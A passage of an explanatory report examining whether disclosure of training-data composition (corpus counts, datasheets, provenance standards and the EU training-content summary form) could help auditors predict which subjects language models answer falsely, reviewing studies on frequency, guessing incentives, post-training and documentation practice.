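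The counting method may be partly to blame. One question asks which two authors were responsible for the *Communist Manifesto*, "published on Feb 21, 1848". The phrase "on Feb 21" counts towards the average just as "Manifesto" does, although it has little to do with whether the model was trained on text about Marx and Engels. Also, 44% of the five-token phrases in NQ-Open questions, including many in ordinary English, appear nowhere in the corpus.

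Better counting does not seem to solve the problem. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used an entity linker, as Kandpal and colleagues had, to count every mention of a question's subject under any name, and compared these counts with the accuracy of ten open models. Accuracy rose with the count when they sorted the questions into 20 groups by frequency, but across individual questions the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.22. Even at the higher figure, the count accounts for only about 5% of the variation between questions (0.22 squared).

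The study mainly tested whether the name used in a question affects a model's answer, and found that it does. In a preliminary test with the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia, replacing the usual name of a person or thing with another name for it changed the answer from right to wrong or the reverse in 23.7% of pairs. For instance, the model correctly called David Guetta a DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. The fact and its count in the corpus are the same in both cases, so that count cannot predict both answers.

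Liu, Wang and colleagues' data show the same weakness, despite the correlation of 0.93. The researchers looked for the document count that best separated known from unknown facts in each language. In one version of the test, the model answered 747 of 914 English questions correctly. The best rule predicted an error whenever a fact appeared in fewer than 108 documents. It was right for 751 questions, four more than if it had always predicted a correct answer. It flagged 18 facts, of which 11 were real errors, and missed the other 156 errors. Across the 12 languages, the best rule beat always guessing the more common outcome by about five percentage points at most, even though the researchers chose and scored each rule on the same facts. This is a harsh test, because when most answers are right, a rule chosen to maximize correct predictions will flag very few facts. Ranking the same facts by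 count might give better results.

In one audit, counts do seem to predict errors. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reports a check of 700 sentences written by language models. The sentences were correct 81% of the time when the two names in them appeared together at least 20 times in an outside body of text, but only 24% of the time when the names never appeared together. This method counts names from an answer the model has already given, so it works as a fact check, but an auditor who wants to set a ranking before asking any questions cannot use it.

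### Why averages and single answers differ

The same data can produce both strong and weak results. Suppose a model answers 400 questions, 100 at each of four counts of relevant documents. The first and last rows follow the results for the largest BLOOM model, and the rest is invented.

| Relevant documents | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 75 |
| 100 | 35 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 55 |
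| 10,000 | 55 | 45 |

Each tenfold increase in documents adds ten correct answers. Across the four rows, the correlation between the logarithm of the count and the share of correct answers is exactly 1.

Across the 400 individual answers, the same correlation is only 0.23. If we pair every correct answer with every wrong one, the correct answer has the higher count in 51% of pairs, and the counts are equal in 24%. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.63. The most accurate way to predict errors from the count is to expect a correct answer only in the last row. This would be right for 250 of the 400 answers, compared with 240 for expecting an error every time.

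Zhang and colleagues and Nishida and colleagues measured similar figures, so their results are compatible with those of Kandpal and colleagues. Many things besides the count affect a single answer, including the question's wording, the name it uses and the strength of competing associations. Much of this variation averages out over 100 questions, so the count predicts fairly well how many answers will be wrong, though it cannot identify which ones.

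### What this means for whole subjects

The kind of audit described earlier ranks subjects using averages over many questions, so the poor results for single answers are not a serious objection to it. Those results would matter more to a user who wanted a warning next to each doubtful answer, but the model's own probabilities would probably serve that user better than corpus counts.

But the high correlations come from questions that researchers grouped by count. Each group mixes questions about football, chemistry and medieval history, so their peculiarities tend to cancel out. An auditor has to group questions by subject, and peculiarities shared by a whole subject do not cancel out. A model will do better than the counts suggest if all the questions on a subject have few possible answers, and worse if they all use unfamiliar abbreviations. Gottesman and colleagues found, for example, that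 a model learned facts about countries and facts about religion at different stages of training. The correlation is therefore likely to be lower than 0.93 when subjects are ranked.

A high count can make some errors more likely. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Larger countries tend to get more mentions, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model can therefore do reasonably well on questions about which of two countries is larger by picking the one with more mentions. A model that does this will make mistakes about small countries that are mentioned often, which are the ones an auditor relying on counts would expect it to know best.

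The example also gives some idea of how finely counts could rank subjects. If accuracy rises by ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents, doubling the documents adds only three points. With 100 questions per subject, each subject's measured accuracy is uncertain by about ten points either way. Counts could then separate subjects with a hundredfold difference in documents, but probably not neighbouring specialities with a twofold difference.

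*Predictable Confabulations* comes closest to a test on whole subjects. It asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in a quality score that ran from 0 to 1. In the middle of the range, ten times as many publications raised the score by about 0.08, while making a Llama model ten times larger raised it by about 0.22. Model size is constant when an auditor ranks topics for a single model, so the 60% overstates how well topic counts alone could predict quality. The publication counts came from OpenAlex, a public catalogue, so the study did not need the models' corpora.

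The best kind of count covers documents that mention both the subject and the answer, so whoever runs it must already know the answer. Disclosure looked most promising for subjects with few verified answers, but for those an auditor would have to count mentions of the subject alone. Kandpal and colleagues found that this count stopped predicting errors when the facts were rare. Anyone who has the answers could also ask the model the questions directly, at least for a sample.

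Most of these studies also measure accuracy, which is k in the earlier formula, rather than the rate of false answers. The difference is minor for models straight out of pretraining, which seldom decline to answer. For a commercial chatbot, an auditor would also need to know how often it declines to answer on each subject, which can't be worked out from these counts.

Finally, the models in these studies are small or old. Christoph and colleagues' models have fewer than half a billion parameters, Gottesman and colleagues' have at most 1 billion, and the nanochat models have about 2 billion. Nishida and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the largest model in any of the newer studies that use counts from a model's own corpus. BLOOM is larger but dates from 2022. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on leading commercial models because those models' corpora are secret.

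It is hard to predict what outsiders would find. Extrapolating from BLOOM, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, because Calderon and colleagues found so many Wikipedia facts stored in GPT-5 and Gemini 3. In the OLMo 2 family, the question-by-question correlation between counts and accuracy fell from 0.21 in the smallest model to 0.15 in the largest, but in the Pythia family it rose with size. If the largest models have learned nearly every fact that appears more than a few dozen times, differences in counts would help predict errors only among the rarest facts, where the counts are least reliable.

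## Why can models with similar data differ in how often they make things up?

How often a model answers "I don't know" depends largely on choices the provider makes after assembling the training data. Two models trained on much the same text can therefore give users false answers at very different rates.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers tend to train models to do well on whatever they measure. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most standard tests reward guessing, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing gives a higher expected score even when p is 0.01. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose one that guesses.

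Taking points away for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs w points, guessing pays on average only when

p > w ÷ (1 + w).

A model should be more than 50% sure before it answers if a wrong answer loses one point, and more than 90% sure if it loses nine points. Kalai and colleagues want ordinary tests to state such a penalty in their instructions. AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test described earlier, deducts one point in its main score. Jackson and colleagues have suggested that a later version could deduct only half a point, which would lower the threshold to 33%.

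Some rankings now give credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 10% of its general Intelligence Index on accuracy in AA-Omniscience and 5% on avoiding hallucination. Accuracy has twice the weight, but wild guessing still doesn't improve a model's score. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and gives false answers to half of the rest. If the second component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, this model gains only from extra guesses that are at least 77% likely to be right. The threshold is so high because the hallucination rate is calculated over only the 40% of questions the model has not answered correctly, so each new false answer raises it more than if it were calculated over all questions.

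Models that know about the same amount can still differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis tested two successive Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 56% and 55% of the questions correctly. Google presumably trained them on much of the same text, yet Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly twice as many false answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close to Gemini 3 Pro on both measures in the same benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has figures for two newer models.

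| Model | Correct answers | False answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | False answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 91% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 8% |

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced many of the questions, mainly to remove those that had become too easy. The most knowledgeable models are still frequent guessers on the new set. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score implies false answers to about 22% of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 59% correctly and only about 5% falsely. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy only to Claude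 Fable 5.2, and it gives false answers to 59% of the questions it does not get right. (Rates from the old and new sets are not comparable. Gemini 4 Argon's was 15% on the first and is 4% on the second.)

Model size does not help much in predicting how often a model makes things up. Among models with published parameters, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. At one point, Artificial Analysis recorded its lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knew few of the answers. An auditor who knew only the model's training data and size would probably have expected one of the highest rates.

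### Facts added after pretraining

Post-training can also cause false answers by teaching a model facts it did not know. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning a pretrained model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, in this case factual questions with answers. The researchers checked which answers the model already knew and varied the share that were new to it. The model learned the new answers more slowly than the ones it already knew. As it learned them, its errors on other questions rose roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of this increase.

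A common explanation is that examples containing facts the model hasn't already learned teach it a habit as well as the facts. Training a model to imitate a reply that states an unfamiliar birthday is much like training it to guess confidently, so many such replies may make it guess more often on other questions.

Whether a fact is new depends on the model. The same 10,000 sample replies could make a small model more likely to make things up, yet have no such effect on a large model that had already learned their contents. Even a full list of the post-training data would not be enough for an auditor, who would also need to know what the model could answer before post-training and how long post-training lasted.

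Later work shows that post-training can also change how far a model relies on what it has memorised. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, gave 31 models a false statement followed by a question about it, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They recorded whether each model gave the memorised answer or the one in the prompt. Mistral publishes its Ministral-3 models in three versions: Base, which has only been pretrained, and Instruct and Reasoning, which have had different post-training. On questions about capitals, the Instruct versions gave the memorised answer 41 percentage points more often than the Base versions, and the Reasoning versions gave it 14 points less often. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, post-training lowered the rate of memorised answers by 10 points.

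A summary of the pretraining corpus would be identical for all three Ministral versions. The experiment shows that two kinds of post-training can move the same pretrained model in opposite directions. It doesn't measure hallucination in the sense used here, because users would usually want a model to ignore a false statement in the prompt.

### When a stronger association wins

A description of the corpus would also miss errors caused by competing associations, as in the Eric Clapton question. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model choosing between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The model may pick Einstein anyway, because his name constantly appears with special relativity in training text, while statements about who did not formulate it are rare. As with small countries that are often mentioned, more documents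 could make the mistake more likely.

In their mathematical account, this happens mainly when the two candidates rarely appear together in the training text. The model then relies mostly on how common each association is. If the training text often compares them, the model can learn which details tell them apart. An auditor would therefore need to count documents that mention both candidates, as well as documents about each.

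To separate these errors from ignorance, Hu and colleagues asked the models about the relevant facts one at a time. Models still got many questions wrong when they had answered correctly about every fact involved. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions in which a familiar association suggests the wrong answer. One example of the problem is a user asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On the 500 questions, the Gemini model they tested was wrong 3.6% of the time, the GPT model 8.8%, the Claude model 16.2% and the DeepSeek model 36.4%. All four providers probably train on much of the same public web text, which associates short distances with walking. But they keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the tenfold difference comes from data and how much from better reasoning.

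Tong and colleagues came closer to holding the data constant. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared several facts, then trained three existing models further on text about them. They varied how often the text connected a shared fact with one person and not the other, and measured how far this shifted each model's preference between the two. All three models came to favour the person more often linked with the fact. The effect was nearly ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2, with Qwen2.5 in between. The researchers changed only the last four layers of each model and measured preferences, not errors, so the ratio may not carry over to full training. Still, counting how often each association appeared in the added text would have given the same result for all three models.

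The strength of an association is also a poor predictor of errors by itself. Tong and colleagues asked models to describe each of two scientists and measured how much more often a keyword from the question came up for one than for the other. The average gap was 34 percentage points on questions the models had answered wrongly and 32 points on those they had answered correctly. Conflict between keywords was more informative. The keywords in a pair favoured different answers in 19.3% of cases when the model was wrong and 13.7% when it was right. An auditor can find such a conflict only by looking at the particular question, and the corpus does not contain the questions users will ask.

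### Text from other models and from the web

Providers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text written by language models. Some of it rewords existing documents. Judging by Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with reworded biographies, a provider could use such text to strengthen a model's knowledge of a rare subject without adding any source, so a list of sources would not show the change.

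In distillation, a provider trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. The student can pick up facts and errors whose sources appear only in the teacher's corpus, so a search of the student's own sources would miss them. A large teacher will also have learned many facts that a small student has not, and training the student to copy the teacher's confident replies may lead it to make things up more often, the effect that Gekhman and colleagues found. The EU's form for public summaries asks about synthetic data, but the name of a teacher model would help an auditor predict gaps only if the auditor also knew the teacher's corpus, or at least its errors.

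Live search weakens the connection further, because the answer may come from a page that the model never trained on. A model may then avoid making things up about a subject that is almost absent from its corpus, but only if it searches. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge but a good sense of their limits may be well suited to answering questions with a search tool, because they can use it when they need to.

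Even after a model retrieves a web page, its answer can follow either the page or what it learned in training. Fouilhé and colleagues tested a rough version of this situation, using deliberately false statements instead of real search results. When they replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the same claim, all 31 models followed the text more often, by 1 to 57 percentage points. A well-written but mistaken web page could presumably lead a model to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have answered correctly.

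Trivial changes to the prompt also affected the answers. Pythia-2.8B, from an older family of open models, followed the false statement 29% of the time, but 93% of the time when the researchers put a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question. In newer families, unrelated text often had the opposite effect. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording of the question moved the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that a model has no stable tendency to rely on either its memory or the text it is given. The corpus would be of little use for predicting such errors.

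### Does the order of subjects survive?

A supporter of disclosure could accept all of this and reply that an auditor only needs to rank subjects by how often the model hallucinates. If post-training halves the hallucination rate on every subject, the ranking stays the same, and the auditor could still use the training data to find the worst subjects.

The reply works if the model abstains equally often on every subject when it does not know the answer. Then a is constant in the formula (1 − k)(1 − a), and the order of subjects depends only on k. But a good model should abstain more on the subjects it knows least, which can change the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's best guess is right on 10% of questions about medieval coins and 60% of questions about regional politics, and that it can judge these odds correctly. If its provider trains it to answer everything, it will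 give false answers to 90% of the questions about coins and 40% of those about politics. If it is instead trained to answer only when it is more than half sure, it will give no false answers about coins but will still answer 40% of the politics questions falsely. Coins are the worst subject for the first version and politics for the second, although both have the same corpus and the same knowledge.

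Real models judge their own knowledge much less well than this, so the order probably changes less in practice. The evidence about what models know is fairly favourable to the reply. Before introducing any false statements, Fouilhé and colleagues tested how well their models recalled six kinds of fact. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters correctly gave at least 85% of capitals and official languages. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test. This coarse ranking of facts seems to hold across model families, and it agrees with the earlier finding that models of every design know common facts better than rare ones.

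Finer rankings by frequency look less reliable. With the false statements included, 17 of the 31 models relied clearly more on memory for countries that people write about often. The pattern disappeared in Qwen3-14B and in Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study. Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that these models may have learned even the rarely mentioned countries thoroughly, since Alibaba reportedly trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia. The second is that the public word-frequency list the researchers used may not match Qwen3's corpus. The first explanation would make frequency less useful whatever its source, while the second would strengthen the case for disclosure.

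In this experiment too, post-training changed reliance on memory more for some subjects than for others. In Qwen3 it reduced reliance on memory by 32 points for official languages and left it unchanged for company headquarters. In the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 it increased reliance on memory by 41 points for capitals but only 7 for athletes' sports. Shifts this uneven could change the ranking of subjects that start close together, though reliance on memory is only loosely related to how often a model guesses.

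AA-Omniscience provides a more direct comparison, but it mainly ranks models within each subject, not subjects within each model. Of the models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science and sixteenth overall. Because the rankings change between subjects, models evidently have their own strengths. Law, say, might still be harder than business for all of them. The published chart doesn't show whether it is, because it colours each model's score relative to other models in the same domain. Jackson and colleagues also chose questions that were difficult for leading models, which would tend to hide natural differences between domains.

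With the underlying scores, researchers could rank the 42 topics by false answers for each model and calculate how well the rankings agree. Ideally, they would include pairs of models with the same pretraining but different post-training.

However, if nearly all models have trouble with the same subjects, the case for disclosure is weaker, because an auditor could find those subjects by testing an open model such as Olmo 3, or from public statistics, without the secret corpus. Disclosure would add most if the ranking of subjects by difficulty differed between models because their data differed, and post-training did not change each model's ranking. The Ministral and Qwen3 results give some reason to doubt that post-training leaves the ranking unchanged.

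## What do datasheets and provenance standards record?

To predict a model's errors from a description of its training data, an auditor needs the description to give at least a rough idea of how much of the training text is about each subject. Since 2018, researchers and companies have proposed several voluntary standard forms for describing datasets. These forms mostly cover who made a dataset, where its contents came from and who may use it. Hardly any have a place to record the amount of text about a particular subject, such as tax law or Māori history.

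### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. The datasheet it proposes is a list of questions in seven groups, which a dataset's creators answer in their own words.

| Group | What the creators describe | Use in finding knowledge gaps |
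|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset and who paid for it | Slight |
| Composition | What the items are, how many there are, whether they are a sample, and any errors or duplicates | Some |
| Collection | How and when they gathered the data, and how they chose the sample | Some |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed or removed, and whether their software is available | Potentially large |
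| Uses | Past uses, possible uses and unsuitable ones | Some, if the creators already know of a weakness |
| Distribution | Who can obtain the dataset, and under what licence | None |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, and how they correct and update it | Slight |

The composition question closest to an auditor's needs is about sampling. If the dataset is a sample, its creators state what larger set it comes from, whether it represents that set (in geographic coverage, for example) and how they checked. For many training corpora, the larger set is the web. A corpus could represent the web perfectly and still contain almost nothing about minor villages or rare diseases, because the web contains little about them. So even a truthful "yes" would not show that the corpus covers any particular subject well.

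Another question covers information missing from individual items, such as a record without a date. The answer would not reveal a subject on which the corpus has no documents. If a dataset identifies groups of people, for instance by age or gender, the creators give the share of each group. None of the questions calls for a similar breakdown by subject, which would be very useful to an auditor.

Collection dates do predict one kind of gap, since a model cannot learn from its corpus about events after the last document. Disclosing these dates would tell auditors little new, because many providers already publish a cut-off date, and auditors can usually find it by asking the model a few questions about recent news.

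The preprocessing questions could be more useful than all the others. Gebru and colleagues hoped that a datasheet would help researchers reconstruct a dataset they could not obtain. If a provider named a public source and released the exact software it used to filter the text, an auditor could rebuild the corpus and count documents in it. This would not work for private or licensed text, or if the provider gave only a vague answer such as "we removed low-quality pages."

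Gebru and colleagues did not intend a datasheet to prove what a dataset contains. They let creators skip questions that do not apply and add others, so a willing provider could include a table of subjects. They acknowledge that a datasheet might reveal proprietary information or expose its publisher to legal risk. When they tested their questions at two large technology companies, product teams tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical questions, so Gebru and colleagues spread those questions among the other sections.

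Two other proposals date from the same year. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for language datasets. These describe the variety of language in the data, the people who produced and labelled it, and the genre and topic of the texts. Data statements are unusual in mentioning topic, but a short description of topics would not show how many documents cover each one. The Dataset Nutrition Label is modelled on food labels and adds statistics that software calculates from the data, such as charts of how pairs of variables are related. Such statistics are better suited to a table of loan applications than to a trillion words of web text.

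### Provenance standards

Provenance standards record where data came from and on what terms people may use it. One set comes from the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large businesses. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas these standards cover: source, lineage (what has happened to the data since), legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions.

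None of these describes subject matter, though an auditor could infer something about it from the sources. If a provider lists a library of court decisions, its model has probably learned some law. But the largest source is often a general web collection, whose name reveals very little about the subjects it covers. The EU's compulsory form has a similar weakness because its main section lists data by type of source (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

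The Alliance's standards serve a different purpose. IBM, which helped create and test them, wanted to know whether they could speed up its internal approval of requests to use data. A company lawyer deciding whether a team may use a dataset needs to know its licence and whether it contains personal information, but not how many of its documents cover a particular subject, such as medieval coins.

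The Alliance, IBM, Microsoft, Intel and others have since proposed a committee at the standards body OASIS to develop common rules. OASIS's *Call for Participation* describes labels for databases, tables and single columns. Column labels are detailed for a business database, but in a text corpus one column may hold the text of every web page, and its label would be the same whether the pages were about football or chemistry. The committee released a draft of version 1.0 for public review in May 2026, according to OASIS's *Data Provenance (DPS) TC* (2026).

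Croissant, a format from the AI consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's licence, files and fields in a way that software can read. For a web corpus, the fields might be the text of each page, its address and a date. A program can then load the data automatically, which would save an auditor some work if the data were public. The dataset's creator can name subjects in the general description or the keywords, but Croissant has no standard field for the amount of text on each subject.

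C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed history of origin and edits to an individual media file, such as a photograph or video. A provider might use this history to keep AI-generated pictures out of a training set. The standard does not record what a whole corpus covers.

Government work on documentation is at an earlier stage. In September 2025 the US standards agency NIST proposed a draft standard with separate templates for datasets and models. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) already uses these templates as a reference for the structure and vocabulary of documentation.

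### The missing datasheet for BookCorpus

Writing a datasheet can still uncover problems if the person writing it examines the data. BookCorpus, a collection of free self-published books from the website Smashwords, helped to train Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT models. Its creators had published only a short description. They reported 11,038 books in 16 genres, including 2,865 romances, and six summary statistics such as the number of words. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, set out to write the datasheet that BookCorpus had never had. The collection was no longer public, but a security flaw in its creators' website let them download the files. (They reported the flaw.)

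They compared the files and found only 7,185 different books. More than a third of the collection was surplus copies, and six books appeared five times each. Another 98 files were empty, and 655 fell short of the 20,000-word minimum. Romance accounted for 26.1% of the files, compared with 16.0% of the books publicly listed on Smashwords in 2021. The site had grown a lot since the collection was made, so part of that difference may reflect changes in what people published there.

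The standard questions do not mention genre, so Bandy and Vincent added a question about it. A standard question does cover redundancies, but someone who answered it from the creators' description would have had no reason to mention any. The datasheet would then have repeated the figure of 11,038 books, and readers could hardly have noticed the mistake. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider such descriptions extremely hard to verify from a trained model alone, partly because a model can memorise a document without ever reproducing it.

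An auditor would want to know about the duplicates, because repetition affects what a model learns. The genres also suggest that models learned few of the facts people look up from BookCorpus, but this is a fairly weak basis for predicting what any particular model knows. BERT also trained on Wikipedia, and Bandy and Vincent did not test what any model knew. They were also not certain that their files were the version Google and OpenAI had used.

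### What a filter removed from C4

Good documentation of a filter may not reveal its effects. C4, the collection of web pages on which Kandpal and colleagues trained their models, came with scripts that anyone could use to recreate it from a public copy of the web. One filter deleted every page containing any word on a public list of obscene and offensive words. C4's creators could have described this step accurately in one sentence of a datasheet.

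Dodge, Sap and colleagues built C4 with and without this filter for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The filter reduced the number of documents by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, and the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The deleted pages were therefore about three times as long, on average, as the ones that remained.

The researchers then used software to sort 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters of similar text. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted, and some were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. When the researchers read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual.

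The filter also affected dialects unevenly, removing 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets assigned the dialect labels, and it may misjudge longer web pages. African American English made up only 0.07% of the documents that remained. These figures put its share before filtering at about 0.11%, so it was already very scarce in the collected web pages, and removing the filter would have helped only a little.

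None of these figures can be worked out from the filter's wording. To find them, Dodge and colleagues needed the deleted pages as well as the final corpus. They recommend that creators document what they exclude, break the corpus down by website, and analyze the text itself. Their own breakdown showed that the website with the most text in C4 was Google Patents, which readers would not guess from the description "web pages". About 51% of a sample of 175,000 pages were hosted in the United States. Nigeria, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 0.03% as many pages as the United States. The exact ratio means little, because it rests on fewer than 30 Nigerian pages and many Nigerian sites may use foreign hosts.

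An auditor with these results could predict, for example, that a model trained on C4 would know less than expected about sexual health or the law on same-sex marriage. This seems to be the best example here of documentation that could predict gaps better than public statistics, since page views would not show what text a badly chosen list of words had removed. Dodge and colleagues expected models to perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they did not measure factual errors, so the prediction about what models know remains untested.

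The work of Dodge and colleagues also suggests that providers could afford to do much more. Running the scripts to recreate C4 cost thousands of dollars, which is a lot for many academics but very little for a company that trains large models. They put a searchable index of the corpus online, an early example of the counting tools that now exist for several open corpora.

### How much developers fill in

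Most evidence on how people use these forms comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. They can describe a model on a page called a model card. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found that 32,111, or 43%, had cards. These models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Developers had filled in the training section most often, on 74.3% of the cards, compared with 17.4% for limitations and 15.4% for evaluation. But only 32.7% of the completed training sections, or about 24% of all cards, discussed the data. Many dealt with technical settings instead. Limits of the data, including poor coverage, came up in 30.1% of the completed limitations sections, or about 5% of all cards. The figures for what the sections discussed are approximate because software identified the themes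 from the wording of sentences. Some developers may also have mentioned coverage elsewhere.

Dataset descriptions were also patchy. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) found in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* that 30.9% of the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 had a non-blank description. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with descriptions, 86% had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on biases, limitations and social impact made up only 2.1% of the text. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that popular models and datasets still tend to have more complete documentation.

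In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked 100 popular datasets on four websites against a list drawn largely from Gebru and colleagues' questions. Creators described the items in 92% of the datasets and gave the number of items in 90%. They explained their sampling, cleaning or labelling in 39%, and gave collection dates in only 19%. Information that could help an auditor was much less common than basic facts about size and format. None of the datasets included the charts of paired variables that the Dataset Nutrition Label recommends.

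More recent surveys are hard to compare with these. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that over 90% covered evaluation, a far higher share than in Liang and colleagues' study. But its sample was much smaller and may have included a larger share of carefully documented models.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used an automatic tool to convert the public information about each model into an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what went into it. Only 39% of these lists named any dataset, and 17% mentioned technical limitations, almost the same share as Liang and colleagues had found four years earlier. Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

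The tool probably caused some of these gaps. It recorded no intended use for any model, although Liang and colleagues had found cards with whole sections on uses. Naming a dataset is also a low standard. Many models on the site are modified versions of other developers' models, and the developers who modified them may name only the small dataset they used and omit the corpus from which the original model learned most of its facts.

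These studies provide little information about the largest commercial providers, which mostly publish their documentation on their own websites. But they suggest that the design of a form strongly affects what people record. Rondina and colleagues found licence terms for all the datasets they checked on OpenML and the UCI repository, but for only 48% of those on Hugging Face. Every dataset they checked on Kaggle had summary statistics, while none on Hugging Face did. The researchers attribute these differences to whether a website has a dedicated field for the information. If they are right, a field for the amount of text on each subject would probably get more answers than a general request to describe the data, especially if software could calculate the figures.

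## What do EU and Californian law require, and what have companies published?

Since August 2025, the EU has required providers to complete a standard form about their training data, and California has required a public description since January 2026. Neither law requires providers to state how much of their training text is about a given subject. The EU form could still be informative, mainly because it requires providers to name the websites from which they collected the most content. When researchers checked in August 2026, no provider had named these websites.

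### The EU form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider that places a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model on the EU market, including free open-source models, to publish a summary of the model's training data. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and include the language models behind chatbots. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers must use the European Commission's form, according to its *General FAQ*. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

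The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and 34 numbered points of explanation. Most of the form's fields cover the kinds of data a provider used and where the data came from.

| Field | What the provider must give | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | The actual number |
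| Types of content | A general description, such as "scientific text" or "source code" | The share of each type |
| Languages | A description, with particular attention to the EU's official languages | The amount of text in each language |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest | The size of each dataset |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | The sellers and the works |
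| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, and a general description of the others | Names that are not public |
| Crawled websites | The crawler's name, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The amount from each domain |
| User data | Yes or no, and which of the provider's services it came from | The amount and the subjects |
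| Synthetic data | Yes or no, and which models produced it | The amount and the subjects |

The size bands reveal very little. The text selected for Olmo 3, with about 6 trillion tokens, is nearly 40 times as large as C4, with 156 billion, but both fall in the middle band. The top band has no upper limit.

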